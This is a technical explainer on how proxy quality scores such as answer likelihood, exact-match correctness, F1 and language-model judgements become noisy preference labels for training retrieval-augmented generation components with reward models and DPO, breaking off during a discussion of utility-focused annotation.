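# Label noise in preference pairs built from proxy quality judgements

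## Preference pairs, reward models and retrieval: the background

A preference pair consists of two candidates for the same input and a label that marks one of them as better. Developers train language models on large collections of such pairs because comparing two outputs is usually easier than writing an ideal one. Label noise means errors in training labels, which in a preference pair means that the wrong candidate is marked as better. When people read both candidates, the noise comes from haste, ambiguity and honest disagreement. In many systems, a program labels the pair without human review. It computes a score that stands in for quality, known as a proxy judgement, and marks the higher-scoring candidate as better.

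Suppose that in 2023 a user asks a question-answering system with web search, "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" The correct answer was no. An annular eclipse, which leaves a ring of sun visible, crossed the country that October, and the next total eclipse was in April 2024. The system tries two search queries. "Solar eclipses United States dates" retrieves a table listing both events, and "what is a total eclipse" retrieves an encyclopaedia entry with no dates. A language model then writes one answer from each document. Using the table, it mistakes the October eclipse for a total one and answers yes. Using the entry, it answers no, which is correct only by chance. A program compares both answers with the correct one and stores a preference pair that ranks the definition query above the dates query. Training on that pair makes the system more likely to search for definitions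 when a question is about dates.

The two searches are invented, but the question comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which lists it among those a model can get right by chance. Both halves of the example also occurred in the paper's data. Leading models of the time answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the retrieved text lacked the necessary information. Joren and colleagues believe this was mostly because the models had already learned the answers in training. The models also answered a fair number of questions wrongly when the text was sufficient. An automatic rater classified the texts as sufficient or not, and its labels matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 test examples, so its mistakes can account for only a small part of these figures.

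### The retrieval pipeline

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents when it receives a question, so the answer doesn't have to depend on what the model learned in training. Chang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* that early systems searched with the user's words and placed the results next to the question. Later designs added steps before and after the search, and a full pipeline now has four parts.

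The query rewriter comes first and turns the user's question into a search query. A search engine needs the singer's name to handle a follow-up such as "and what about her second album?" Wording matters even for complete questions. In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small rewriter for PubMed, a database of medical literature. The original queries found about 10 per cent of the target publications within the first 3,000 results, and the rewritten ones found 65 per cent.

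Given a query, the retriever searches the whole collection and returns a short list of documents. A sparse retriever (BM25 is the standard example) scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever converts queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Both kinds have to be fast because the collection may hold millions of documents.

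The reranker, which can be slower, reads the question together with the candidates on the short list and reorders them. In *Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026), the list holds up to 50 candidates. The generator is the language model that writes an answer from the question and the highest-ranked documents.

Preference pairs can train most of this pipeline. For a query rewriter, each pair contains two queries for the same question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Query Rewriting*, preferred the query whose retrieved passages made the known answer more probable. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC-RAG*, preferred the query that retrieved more of the paragraphs annotated as evidence. For a reranker, each pair contains two documents, and Chang and colleagues preferred the document with which a frozen generator (one whose parameters stay fixed) answered correctly.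 For a generator, each pair contains two answers, as in *Stable-RAG* (2026).

Retrievers are a partial exception because they are usually trained contrastively, with one positive document set against many negatives at once, as in *Pix2Evidence* (2026). The same errors can enter if the positive is chosen using a proxy. Some rewriters also do without pairs and learn directly from the score by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for each. Jiang and colleagues used retrieval scores as the reward. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) describes a rewriter whose only reward is the accuracy of a frozen downstream model.

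### Gold passages and retrieval scores

To check a ranking of documents, researchers need to know which documents should rank highest. A gold passage is one that a dataset's annotators have marked as containing evidence for the answer. For example, a question with ten passages, two of which contain the supporting facts, has two gold passages.

Recall at k is the share of a question's gold passages that appear among the first k results. If a question has two gold passages and one is in the top three, recall at 3 is 1/2. Definitions vary slightly, and Yan and colleagues count only the gold passages that the retriever had shortlisted, which is fair to a reranker because it cannot recover passages it never received. By that measure, their mid-sized reranker reached an average recall at 3 of 76.7 per cent over nine benchmarks, against 62.1 per cent for the retriever's order.

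Mean reciprocal rank is the average, across questions, of 1 divided by the position of the first gold passage. If the first gold passages for three questions are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. A system scores higher when it places one gold passage nearer the top, and any further gold passages don't affect the score.

Retrieval scores are computed without the generator, so they can differ from answer quality. *AuditKIT* (2026) gives a small example using six questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from more than one paragraph. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them gold. Two word-matching retrievers each passed their top three paragraphs to the same small generator. BM25 found nine of the twelve gold paragraphs and the other retriever found seven, but the generator answered two of the six questions correctly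 with each. Moving the question from after the paragraphs to before them changed the answer scores but not the retrieval scores. Six questions are too few to rank the retrievers, but they show that answer quality depends on things the retriever does not control.

Studies disagree about how closely answer quality depends on retrieval quality. *ANN Search* (2026) degraded the search until it returned only 40 per cent of the documents closest to the query, yet the similarity between generated and human-written answers changed by at most 1.2 per cent on HotpotQA. However, that figure measures recall of nearest neighbours rather than gold passages, and other nearby documents may well contain the same facts. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), by contrast, found that scores counting the separate pieces of information a good answer needs predicted answer quality reliably. They did so especially when retrieval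 and generation had the same aim, and less well in complex pipelines that search several times.

Distinguishing relevance from usefulness makes the disagreement easier to understand. A document is relevant if it concerns the topic of the question. It is useful to the extent that it helps a given generator answer correctly, so the same document can be useful to one generator and useless to another. *CAR* (2026) also stresses this dependence on the generator. The eclipse table is relevant and contains the answer, but the generator in the example did worse with it than with no document.

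### From pairs to a training loss

A set of labelled pairs becomes a training signal by way of a probability model. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every candidate a hidden score, its reward, and makes the label depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two candidates for the same input, $a \succ b$ means that the label prefers $a$, $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are their rewards, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to the reward of every candidate for an input leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a reward has meaning only relative to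 the rewards of other candidates for that input.

When two candidates' rewards differ by 2, the model predicts that about 12 labels in 100 will favour the candidate with the lower reward. When they differ by 5, it predicts fewer than 1 in 100. The model can therefore fit frequent wrong labels on clear-cut pairs only by changing the rewards.

A reward model is a network trained to estimate $r$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

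$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains triples: an input $x$, the preferred candidate $y_w$ (w for winner) and the rejected candidate $y_l$ (l for loser). The network with parameters $\phi$ gives each candidate the score $r_\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the reward model's margin. A pair's loss is 0.13 if the margin is 2 in favour of the labelled winner and 2.13 if it is 2 in favour of the loser. The second pair also gets more than seven times as much weight in the parameter update. This weighting is sensible when the label is right, since training then concentrates on the model's mistakes, but a wrong label gives the most weight to pairs the model had ordered correctly.

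In the classical procedure, reinforcement learning then trains a policy, the model whose outputs are to improve, to earn high rewards. The policy pays a penalty for straying from a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the policy that best balances reward against penalty:

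$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In this expression $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces output $y$ for input $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference policy, $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of straying, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference policy with extra weight on outputs of high reward. Solving for the reward gives

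$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both candidates in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Let $\theta$ denote the parameters of the policy in training, and let $\rho_\theta(y)$ be the factor by which training has so far changed the probability of output $y$ for the input $x$: its probability under the policy, divided by its probability under the reference policy. Putting the difference in rewards into the Bradley–Terry model then yields the DPO loss:

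$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss falls when the policy favours the preferred output over the rejected one more strongly than the reference policy does. At the start the two policies are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.693. If training on the eclipse pair doubles the probability of the definition query and halves that of the dates query, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss on that pair falls to 0.63.

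The number $\beta$ penalizes departures from the reference policy and scales the margin. Zhao warns that a large $\beta$ can make training more sensitive to noisy labels, because it turns modest differences into confident preferences. A larger $\beta$ also has an opposing effect, since a smaller change in the policy is then enough to satisfy any given label, right or wrong.

### One loss, different labels

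Both losses take only the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ as input. They have no term for where the label came from or how likely it is to be wrong, so a pair checked by an expert carries the same weight as the eclipse pair.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show why the origin of the labels matters. They trained one query rewriter for conversational questions with DPO, using labels from three sources: the rank of the annotated gold passage, the probability of the known answer given the retrieved passages, and the rank of the passage that shared the most words with the answer, used as a stand-in for the gold passage. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the gold passage on two benchmarks, with BM25 as the retriever.

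| Source of the labels | QReCC | TopiOCQA |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.459 | 0.163 |
| Rank of the gold passage | 0.519 | 0.206 |
| Probability of the known answer | 0.523 | 0.205 |
| Rank of the passage with the most words in common | 0.505 | 0.131 |

Answer probability, a proxy that needs no annotated passages, did as well here as the gold labels. Word overlap worked on QReCC, where answers stay close to the wording of their sources and the passage chosen by overlap was the gold passage 82 per cent of the time. On TopiOCQA, where answers are worded more freely, the same method left the rewriter worse than before preference training. These figures measure only retrieval, not how often the final answers were correct.

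A proxy label can be nearly as good as an annotated one, or it can do harm, but the loss is computed as if it were correct either way. The effect of proxy labels on a reward model or policy depends on how often they are wrong and on which pairs, and neither can be determined from the loss alone.

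## How answer quality is turned into preference labels

Building preference pairs requires a score for each candidate answer and a rule for turning scores into pairs. The rule matters most when two scores are equal or nearly equal, because the builder must either drop the pair or pick a winner anyway. In the eclipse example, one answer was right and the other wrong, so the winner was obvious. Published methods often use finer scores and compare more candidates, and they differ widely in how they handle close cases.

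In the formulas below, $x$ is the question, $d$ a document, $y^*$ the known correct answer and $G$ the generator.

### Likelihood of a known answer

A language model can compute the probability of any text, including an answer it would not have written. If a dataset supplies correct answers, a document can be tested by placing it before the question and measuring how probable the correct answer becomes. This takes little compute because the model processes the whole answer in one pass and generates nothing.

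Zhang and colleagues use this test to compare search queries in AdaQR, their 2024 method for conversational questions. Their rewriter samples three versions of the user's question, and each version retrieves five passages. A pretrained model, Mistral-7B, then computes the log-probability of the known answer once for each passage $p_k$:

$$S_k = \log p(y^* \mid x, p_k)$$

Here $x$ includes the conversation so far and the user's original question. The rewritten question stays out of the prompt, so only the passages can affect the result. The score of a rewrite $q$ is a weighted average over its five passages:

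$$e(q) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k S_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\exp(s_j)}$$

The retriever's score for passage $k$ is $s_k$, so passages near the top of the list count for more. A score based on a single passage would be unreliable, since BM25 ranked the gold passage first for only 36.4 per cent of the QReCC training questions.

Two rewrites form a preference pair if their scores differ by more than a threshold $\delta$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1:

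$$e(q_w) - e(q_l) > \delta$$

Three rewrites yield at most three pairs, and none if all the scores are close together. On a log scale, a difference of 0.1 means the answer becomes roughly 10 per cent more probable. The formula does not divide by answer length, so a twenty-token answer passes the threshold when each token becomes just over half a per cent more probable. The same $\delta$ is also stricter for some types of score than for others. Zhang and colleagues note that it produces different numbers of pairs when they replace answer probability with the rank of the gold passage.

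The AdaQR paper calls $e(q)$ a marginal probability, but the formula averages log-probabilities, whereas a true marginal averages probabilities, so the two can rank the same rewrites differently. Suppose rewrites A and B each retrieve two equally weighted passages. A's passages give the answer probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0004, while both of B's give it 0.05. The average probability is 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B. The average log-probability is −4.4 for A and −3.0 for B, so the AdaQR score prefers B because A's useless passage outweighs its excellent one.

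A similar score for single documents comes from REPLUG, a method for training retrievers. As Kim and Baek (2025), in *Syntriever*, describe it, REPLUG doesn't build pairs. It trains the retriever to spread its preferences over the retrieved passages in the same proportions as the passages' effect on the probability of the correct answer. Chang and colleagues turned the idea into a pairwise rule to compare with their own. They score each of ten documents by the average log-probability per token of the known answer:

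$$\ell(d) = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log p_G\big(y^*_t \mid x, d, y^*_{<t}\big)$$

$|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y^*_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$. The document with the highest score is labelled as preferred over the one with the lowest. There is no minimum gap between the scores, so every question produces a pair, even if the ten scores differ only in the third decimal place.

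Both scores use the model's probability for each token given the correct earlier tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the generator gives the first a probability of 0.1 and the second, given the first, 0.99. The geometric mean is about 0.31 per token, which looks respectable. But if the generator were writing freely, it would probably have begun with a different word and never reached the second token. Both scores also require access to the model's probabilities, and Kim and Baek point out that these are mostly unavailable for the latest commercial models.

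### Correctness of the generated answer

The more direct test is to let the generator answer and check the result. Chang and colleagues do this for questions about images, where each document is a short written explanation. A document's usefulness is 1 if the generator answers correctly with it and 0 otherwise:

$$u(d) = \mathbf{1}\big[G(x, d) = y^*\big]$$

For each question, the current reranker sorts 100 retrieved documents and passes the top ten to the frozen generator, which reads them one at a time in that order. The first document that leads to a correct answer becomes the winner, and the first that leads to a wrong answer becomes the loser. If all ten lead to the same outcome, the question produces no pair.

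The score has only two values, so most comparisons can end in ties. If three of ten documents lead to a correct answer, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and the other 24 are ties. Chang and colleagues use one of the 21, pairing the reranker's highest-ranked success with its highest-ranked failure. The reranker's top document is always one of the two, so each pair either confirms its first choice or contradicts it.

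The procedure stops once it has found both documents, which should save generator calls, but the algorithm as written can stop only between batches. The default batch of 16 is larger than the pool of ten, so the generator still processes every document. A cache of earlier predictions saves more calls when the researchers repeat the labelling with an updated reranker.

The questions are multiple-choice or yes/no, so answers are easy to check automatically. On the yes/no dataset, several people answered each question, and an answer that matches at least three of them earns full marks. Chang and colleagues give no partial credit, so an answer that matches two annotators is labelled wrong, just like one that matches none.

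They also have the generator always choose its most probable next token, which makes its answer repeatable. With random sampling, the same document could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *TRIO*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) sample 16 answers from each set of retrieved text to train a component that decides when to stop searching. They label the text sufficient if all 16 answers are correct and insufficient if all 16 are wrong, and leave out text with mixed results. Text that leads to a correct answer 90 per cent of the time has only a 19 per cent chance of being labelled sufficient.

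### Gain over a baseline answer

A correct answer doesn't show that the document helped, because the generator might have known the answer already. TRIO addresses this by measuring improvement. The system searches in rounds, and a new query earns the change in answer quality that its results bring about:

$$R_q = F_1(y_{n+1}, y^*) - F_1(y_n, y^*)$$

The generator writes $y_n$ from the text found in the first $n$ rounds and $y_{n+1}$ after the new results arrive. The baseline $y_n$ therefore already uses earlier search results. $F_1$ measures word overlap as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers.

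Ren and colleagues use the gain as a reward in GRPO rather than storing preference pairs. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for one input and favours those with above-average rewards. If the sampled queries share the same earlier answer, subtracting its $F_1$ lowers every score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, as it would for stored pairs. However, the sign of the gain shows whether the new results helped or did harm. A builder could use it to drop pairs in which neither query helped, whereas ranking alone would still favour the less harmful one.

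Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, use a different baseline in their method, RRPO. The reranker picks documents one at a time from 100 candidates, and after each pick a frozen generator answers from the documents chosen so far. The reward for an answer is

$$R = \mathrm{EM} + F_1 + \mathrm{Hit}.$$

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the response is identical to the known answer and 0 otherwise. Hit is 1 if the response contains the known answer and −1 otherwise. The choice of score can change which of two responses wins. Four invented responses to "Who wrote *Moby-Dick*?", with the known answer "Herman Melville", illustrate this.

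| Generated answer | Exact match | F1 | RRPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herman Melville | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Herman Melville, American novelist and poet | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Melville | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Nathaniel Hawthorne | 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

A reader would accept the first three answers. Exact match gives the second and third the same score as the wrong answer, $F_1$ scores "Melville" above the longer reply, and the RRPO reward scores the longer reply much higher.

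The baseline in RRPO is the reward $V_t$ that the same generator earns from the top $t$ documents of the original, untrained reranker. The training signal at step $t$ builds on

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \gamma = 0.99.$$

This $\delta_t$ is unrelated to AdaQR's threshold. It rises when the new selection beats the original one, but it can also be positive or negative when the two tie. If both selections earn 3 at every step, $\delta_t$ is 2.97 at each step before the last, and if both earn −1, it is −0.99. Wu and colleagues then rescale the accumulated signal against recent questions. Ties therefore tend to reinforce the reranker's choices on easy questions and discourage them on hard ones.

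To get feedback when selecting three documents, the method generates six answers, three for the new selection and three for the baseline. The generator always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so Wu and colleagues store its answers and reuse them, which cuts the number of calls by nearly half in the later stages of training.

### Judgements by a language model

Word matching fails when a correct answer can take many forms. *Rank4Gen* (Fan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge instead. Its candidates are ordered sets of documents, because both the choice and order of documents can affect an answer. Ten documents allow almost 9.9 million ordered selections, so the paper tests only a small sample. Some sets contain just the supporting documents in different orders. Others add distractors and place the evidence at the beginning, at the end or in other fixed positions.

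A generator answers the question from each document set, and there are about 12.6 sets per question on average. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, sees the known answer and all the responses from that generator. It ranks the responses on their reasoning and final answer, and marks each as correct or incorrect. The set behind the best response becomes the winner, and the set behind the worst becomes the loser. Where possible, both sets contain only supporting documents, so the label often concerns only the order of the documents.

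Fan and colleagues repeat this for seven generators and attach each generator's name and description to its pairs, so the same set of documents can win for one generator and lose for another without contradiction. The 141,531 questions give 990,717 pairs, one for each combination of question and generator. At 12.6 document sets per combination, that comes to about 12.5 million generated answers.

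If a generator answers correctly from every ordering of the supporting documents, there is no failure to use as the loser. To still get exactly one pair, Fan and colleagues assemble a losing set at random from the other documents. The label therefore assumes that these documents would have done worse, since no answer was generated from them.

Kim and Baek compare passages without generating answers. Their retriever fetches a few passages, and a language model reads two at a time and picks the one more relevant to answering the question. This works with commercial models that don't reveal probabilities, and it doesn't require a known answer. However, the resulting label records the model's judgement of a passage rather than a measurement of how useful the passage is to a generator. Kim and Baek expect many of the choices to be difficult because both passages come from the top of the retriever's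 list, yet the comparison doesn't allow ties.

### Labels taken from passages

The older alternative ignores the generator and asks how well a query retrieves known evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *References Indeed Matter?*, set out the standard procedure for query rewriters. Each of $M$ rewrites retrieves a list of passages and receives a score for how highly the gold passages rank in it. The rewrites are then in order from best to worst, and every one beats all those below it:

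$$\tilde q^{\,i} \succ \tilde q^{\,j} \quad \text{whenever } i < j, \qquad 1 \le i, j \le M$$

Here $\tilde q^{\,1}$ is the rewrite with the highest score. Five rewrites give ten pairs. The formula has no threshold, so two rewrites with equal scores still form a pair, in whatever order the sorting left them. Equal scores are easy to get, for example when neither rewrite finds a gold passage.

Computing these labels takes only a search per rewrite. The annotation is expensive because someone has to work out what each question in a conversation refers to and find the passage that answers it, which sometimes takes specialist knowledge. Even QReCC, an established benchmark, has gold passages for only 8,209 of its 16,451 test questions.

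To create word-overlap labels when only the answer is known, Zhang and colleagues rank the rewrites by the position of the passage with the highest $F_1$ against the answer. The $F_1$ between answers and true gold passages averages 0.70 in QReCC but only 0.39 in TopiOCQA.

Kim and colleagues use the known answer as a search query and treat the passages it retrieves as gold. Short answers make poor queries, so a rewriter first adds context. For example, it adds to "A story of whale" that Melville wrote *Moby-Dick*. The labels still depend on the retriever, because it supplies both the gold passages and the results being compared.

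### What the rules cost and how they treat ties

The rules differ in the data they need, how often they call a language model, and how they handle candidates with equal scores. The call counts below use the settings described above and exclude calls made to produce the candidates.

| Method | Data needed for labelling | Work per question | Equal or close scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaQR | Known answer, model probabilities | 15 probability scores | Dropped if the gap is 0.1 or less |
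| REPLUG-style pairs | Known answer, model probabilities | 10 probability scores | Highest still beats lowest |
| Chang and colleagues | Known answer that a program can check | Up to 10 short answers | Question skipped if all outcomes match |
| TRIO | Known answer | One answer per sampled query, plus the baseline | Equal rewards, no preference |
| RRPO | Known answer | 6 answers for 3 documents, 10 for 5 | A draw can still change the reranker |
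| Rank4Gen | Known answer, supporting documents | About 12.6 answers and one ranking per generator | Random loser if every ordering succeeds |
| Syntriever | Question and retrieved passages | One comparison per pair | No tie allowed |
| Gold-passage rank | Gold passages | One search per rewrite | Order left by sorting |
| Word overlap | Known answer | One search per rewrite, plus word matching | Dropped if the gap is within the threshold |

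If the generator can answer a question from memory, it may reply correctly whichever of ten documents it reads. In that case, Chang and colleagues' correctness rule produces no pair, but the REPLUG-style rule still pairs the document that makes the correct answer most probable with the one that makes it least probable. Rank4Gen can pair the supporting documents with a random set that would have led to the same correct answer, and a gold-passage rule can prefer one query to another even though the generator needed neither.

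## What makes a proxy label wrong

The correctness rule and the gold-passage rule measure different things, so they can label the same two documents differently without either label being wrong. A label can be called wrong only against a stated reference order, meaning the order it should have matched. Three reference orders are in common use, and the same label can match one but not another.

### Three reference orders

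Topical relevance is the order in which annotators rank documents for a question. If a dataset marks only gold passages, each gold passage ranks above all the unmarked ones, which tie with each other. The order is the same for every generator because it depends only on the question and the documents.

Usefulness depends on the generator as well. It is the change that a document makes to the generator's chance of answering correctly:

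$$U_G(d) = P(G \text{ is correct} \mid x, d) - P(G \text{ is correct} \mid x)$$

As with the gain in TRIO, subtracting the baseline doesn't change the order of the documents.

Under true correctness, one document ranks above another if the answer the generator actually wrote for it was true and the answer it wrote for the other was false. The ranking doesn't depend on why the answers differed or how the scoring rule scored their wording.

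*Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap between relevance and usefulness with the question "Why do leaves change color?" One passage describes the red and yellow of autumn leaves, another mentions the tourists who come to see them, and a third explains that trees stop producing chlorophyll, which exposes other pigments. All three are relevant, but only the third helps answer the question. The researchers also created passages that were relevant but false. For some questions they replaced the correct name or date in the gold passage, and for others they had ChatGPT write realistic evidence for a false claim. Language models were highly receptive to the passages ChatGPT wrote. An annotator who judges only whether a passage is on topic could rank a false one as high as the original.

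A proxy label can disagree with a reference order in three ways. A pair is reversed if the proxy ranks the two candidates in the opposite order from the reference. It is missed if the proxy ties two candidates that the reference ranks, and spurious if the proxy ranks two candidates that the reference ties.

The error rate of proxy labels can depend on what they are checked against. Suppose a generator samples its answers to a yes/no question. It is right 80 per cent of the time when given the document that contains the evidence, and 50 per cent of the time when given an uninformative document, because it has to guess. A program samples one answer with each document and prefers the document whose answer was correct. It ranks the informative document higher in 40 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.5) and the uninformative one higher in 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5). The other half are ties. These labels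 contain no errors as a record of which sampled answers were correct, but as a measure of which document is more useful, they reverse one in five of the ordered pairs and miss every tied pair.

If the generator always picks its most probable next token, its chance of being correct with a given prompt is either 0 or 1. Usefulness and true correctness then coincide for that prompt, and repeating the test can't distinguish a lucky guess from a useful document. To distinguish them, a tester has to vary the input, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options.

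### Four ways for an answer to mislead

In the four cases below, the proxy takes one answer per document and checks it by exact match. Document A is a gold passage, and the generator usually answers correctly from it. Documents B and C lack the evidence needed to answer.

The generator may be able to answer correctly without either document, in which case it answers correctly with both A and B, and the proxy ties them. The tie is a missed pair if the reference is relevance, but it is correct if the reference is usefulness or true correctness, because A made no difference. A likelihood score with no minimum gap would still rank one document above the other, and that pair would be spurious for both usefulness and true correctness. Joren and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common.

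The effect of a lucky guess on a yes/no question depends on the other document in the pair. If the generator reads the right answer in A and guesses it from B, the resulting tie is a missed pair when judged by either relevance or usefulness. If it guesses right from B and wrong from C, the label ranks one useless document above another, which is a spurious pair by both standards. Judged by the true correctness of the answers, both labels are right. Chang and colleagues' procedure, which pairs the first success among ten documents with the first failure, can make this second kind of error. If all ten documents were useless and each guess were an independent coin toss, the chance of all ten outcomes matching would be only 2 in 1,024, so nearly every question would produce a spurious pair. Real guesses are less independent, because a model that leans towards "no" will tend to give that answer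 whatever the document.

The generator may also misread the right document, A. Judged by relevance, the result is a missed pair if B also leads to a wrong answer, and a reversed label if B leads to a right answer by luck. Judging the label by usefulness requires knowing whether the generator misreads A consistently. If the misreading was a one-off, A is still the more useful document and the label is wrong. If the generator misreads A every time, A is no use to it, so a preference for B is right for that generator but wrong for one that reads better. The eclipse pair combines a misreading with a lucky guess, so its label is reversed when judged by relevance, even though the preferred query led to the true answer.

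In the fourth case, the answer is right but the scoring rule rejects its wording, as when exact match requires the full name and rejects "Melville". If B's answer is wrong, the proxy ties a right answer with a wrong one, and the pair is missed against all three references. If the generator could already answer correctly without A or B, and it gives the full name with B in its input, the proxy ranks B higher. That preference is spurious against usefulness and true correctness, and reversed against relevance.

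| What happened | Proxy label | Against relevance | Against usefulness | Against true correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator knew the answer, both accepted | Tie | Missed | Right | Right |
| Read the answer in A, guessed it from B | Tie | Missed | Missed | Right |
| Guessed right from B, wrong from C | B over C | Spurious | Spurious | Right |
| Misread A, answered wrongly from B | Tie | Missed | Missed, if a slip | Right |
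| Misread A, guessed right from B | B over A | Reversed | Reversed, if a slip | Right |
| Right answer from A rejected, wrong answer from B | Tie | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Generator knew the answer, only A's wording rejected | B over A | Reversed | Spurious | Spurious |

All seven labels are errors against relevance, but only the last two are errors against true correctness. Exact match can reverse a pair against true correctness only if it accepts a false answer, which requires the stored answer to be wrong. Word overlap can reverse a pair even when the stored answer is right. If the stored answer is "Herman Melville", the wrong answer "Herman Wouk" has an $F_1$ of 0.50, while the correct answer "Herman Melville, who also wrote Billy Budd" has 0.44.

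### The case for usefulness

Those who take usefulness as the standard argue that the retriever's purpose in this kind of system is to help the generator answer. Ranking a gold passage first gains nothing if the passage doesn't help with that. On this view, disagreement with relevance labels shows which documents are useful to this generator and which are unnecessary, and a reranker should learn that distinction.

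*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. Its method, eRAG, gives the generator one retrieved document at a time and uses the score of the resulting answer as that document's label. A standard ranking metric then combines the labels of all the documents retrieved for a question into one score for the retriever.

To test eRAG, Salemi and Zamani retrieved 50 Wikipedia passages per question and had the generator answer from all of them. They then compared how well different kinds of document label predicted the quality of that answer. The table shows their results for passages retrieved with BM25, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Each figure is the highest among the ranking metrics they tried.

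| Source of the document labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer generated from the document (eRAG) | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Document contains the known answer | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Annotated source article | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Relevance judged by a language model | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

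The first three benchmarks test factual question answering, FEVER tests claim verification, and Wizard of Wikipedia tests conversational replies. On all five, relevance labels from annotators or a model had little relation to the final answer.

The comparison puts relevance labels at a disadvantage because the annotations mark whole Wikipedia articles, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage of a marked article as relevant, including passages that have nothing to do with the question. Labelling passages by whether they contain the known answer, which is also a crude stand-in for relevance, did much better, so a gold label for the exact passage might have too.

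eRAG also has a built-in advantage, because its labels and the final answers share a generator and a scoring rule. If the generator knows an answer, all 50 documents earn a good label and the final answer is right. If the scoring rule rejects the generator's usual wording, all 50 fail and so does the final answer. Both kinds of question raise the correlation without revealing anything about the documents. It is suspicious that the correlation is highest on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several paragraphs, so that no single document should be enough.

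On FEVER, the correlation is 0.59 if the ranking metric uses the position of the first document that led to a correct verdict, but only 0.30 if it records whether any of the 50 documents did. Guessing would explain the lower figure, because a generator that guesses between a few fixed verdicts will be right with at least one document almost every time.

The generators were language models with 60 million and 220 million parameters, much smaller than most in use now. Salemi and Zamani found no significant difference between the two sizes. But each model labelled documents for its own use, so the test doesn't show that one generator's labels suit another.

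### The case for relevance

Defenders of relevance labels reply that a gold passage stays relevant when an operator replaces the generator, whereas usefulness labels have to be computed again. An encyclopaedia entry with no dates isn't evidence of when an eclipse occurs, even if the generator guesses the date correctly after reading it, and the table of dates is relevant even if the generator misreads it. On this view, labels that depend on one generator's answers teach a retriever that generator's quirks.

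Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for both sides in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*. They trained the same retriever on about 491,000 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches, and changed only the source of the labels and the loss used with each source. The labels covered 31 passages per query, one of which a human annotator had marked as relevant.

The first retriever learned from the human labels. The second learned from REPLUG labels, which are based on the probability of the known answer given each passage. The third learned from what Zhang, Tang and colleagues call utility labels. To produce them, Qwen-2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model, selected the relevant passages, wrote an answer from them and then selected the passages that were useful for producing that answer. Utility labels are therefore the model's judgements, and nobody checked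 whether a passage made a generator's answer more accurate.

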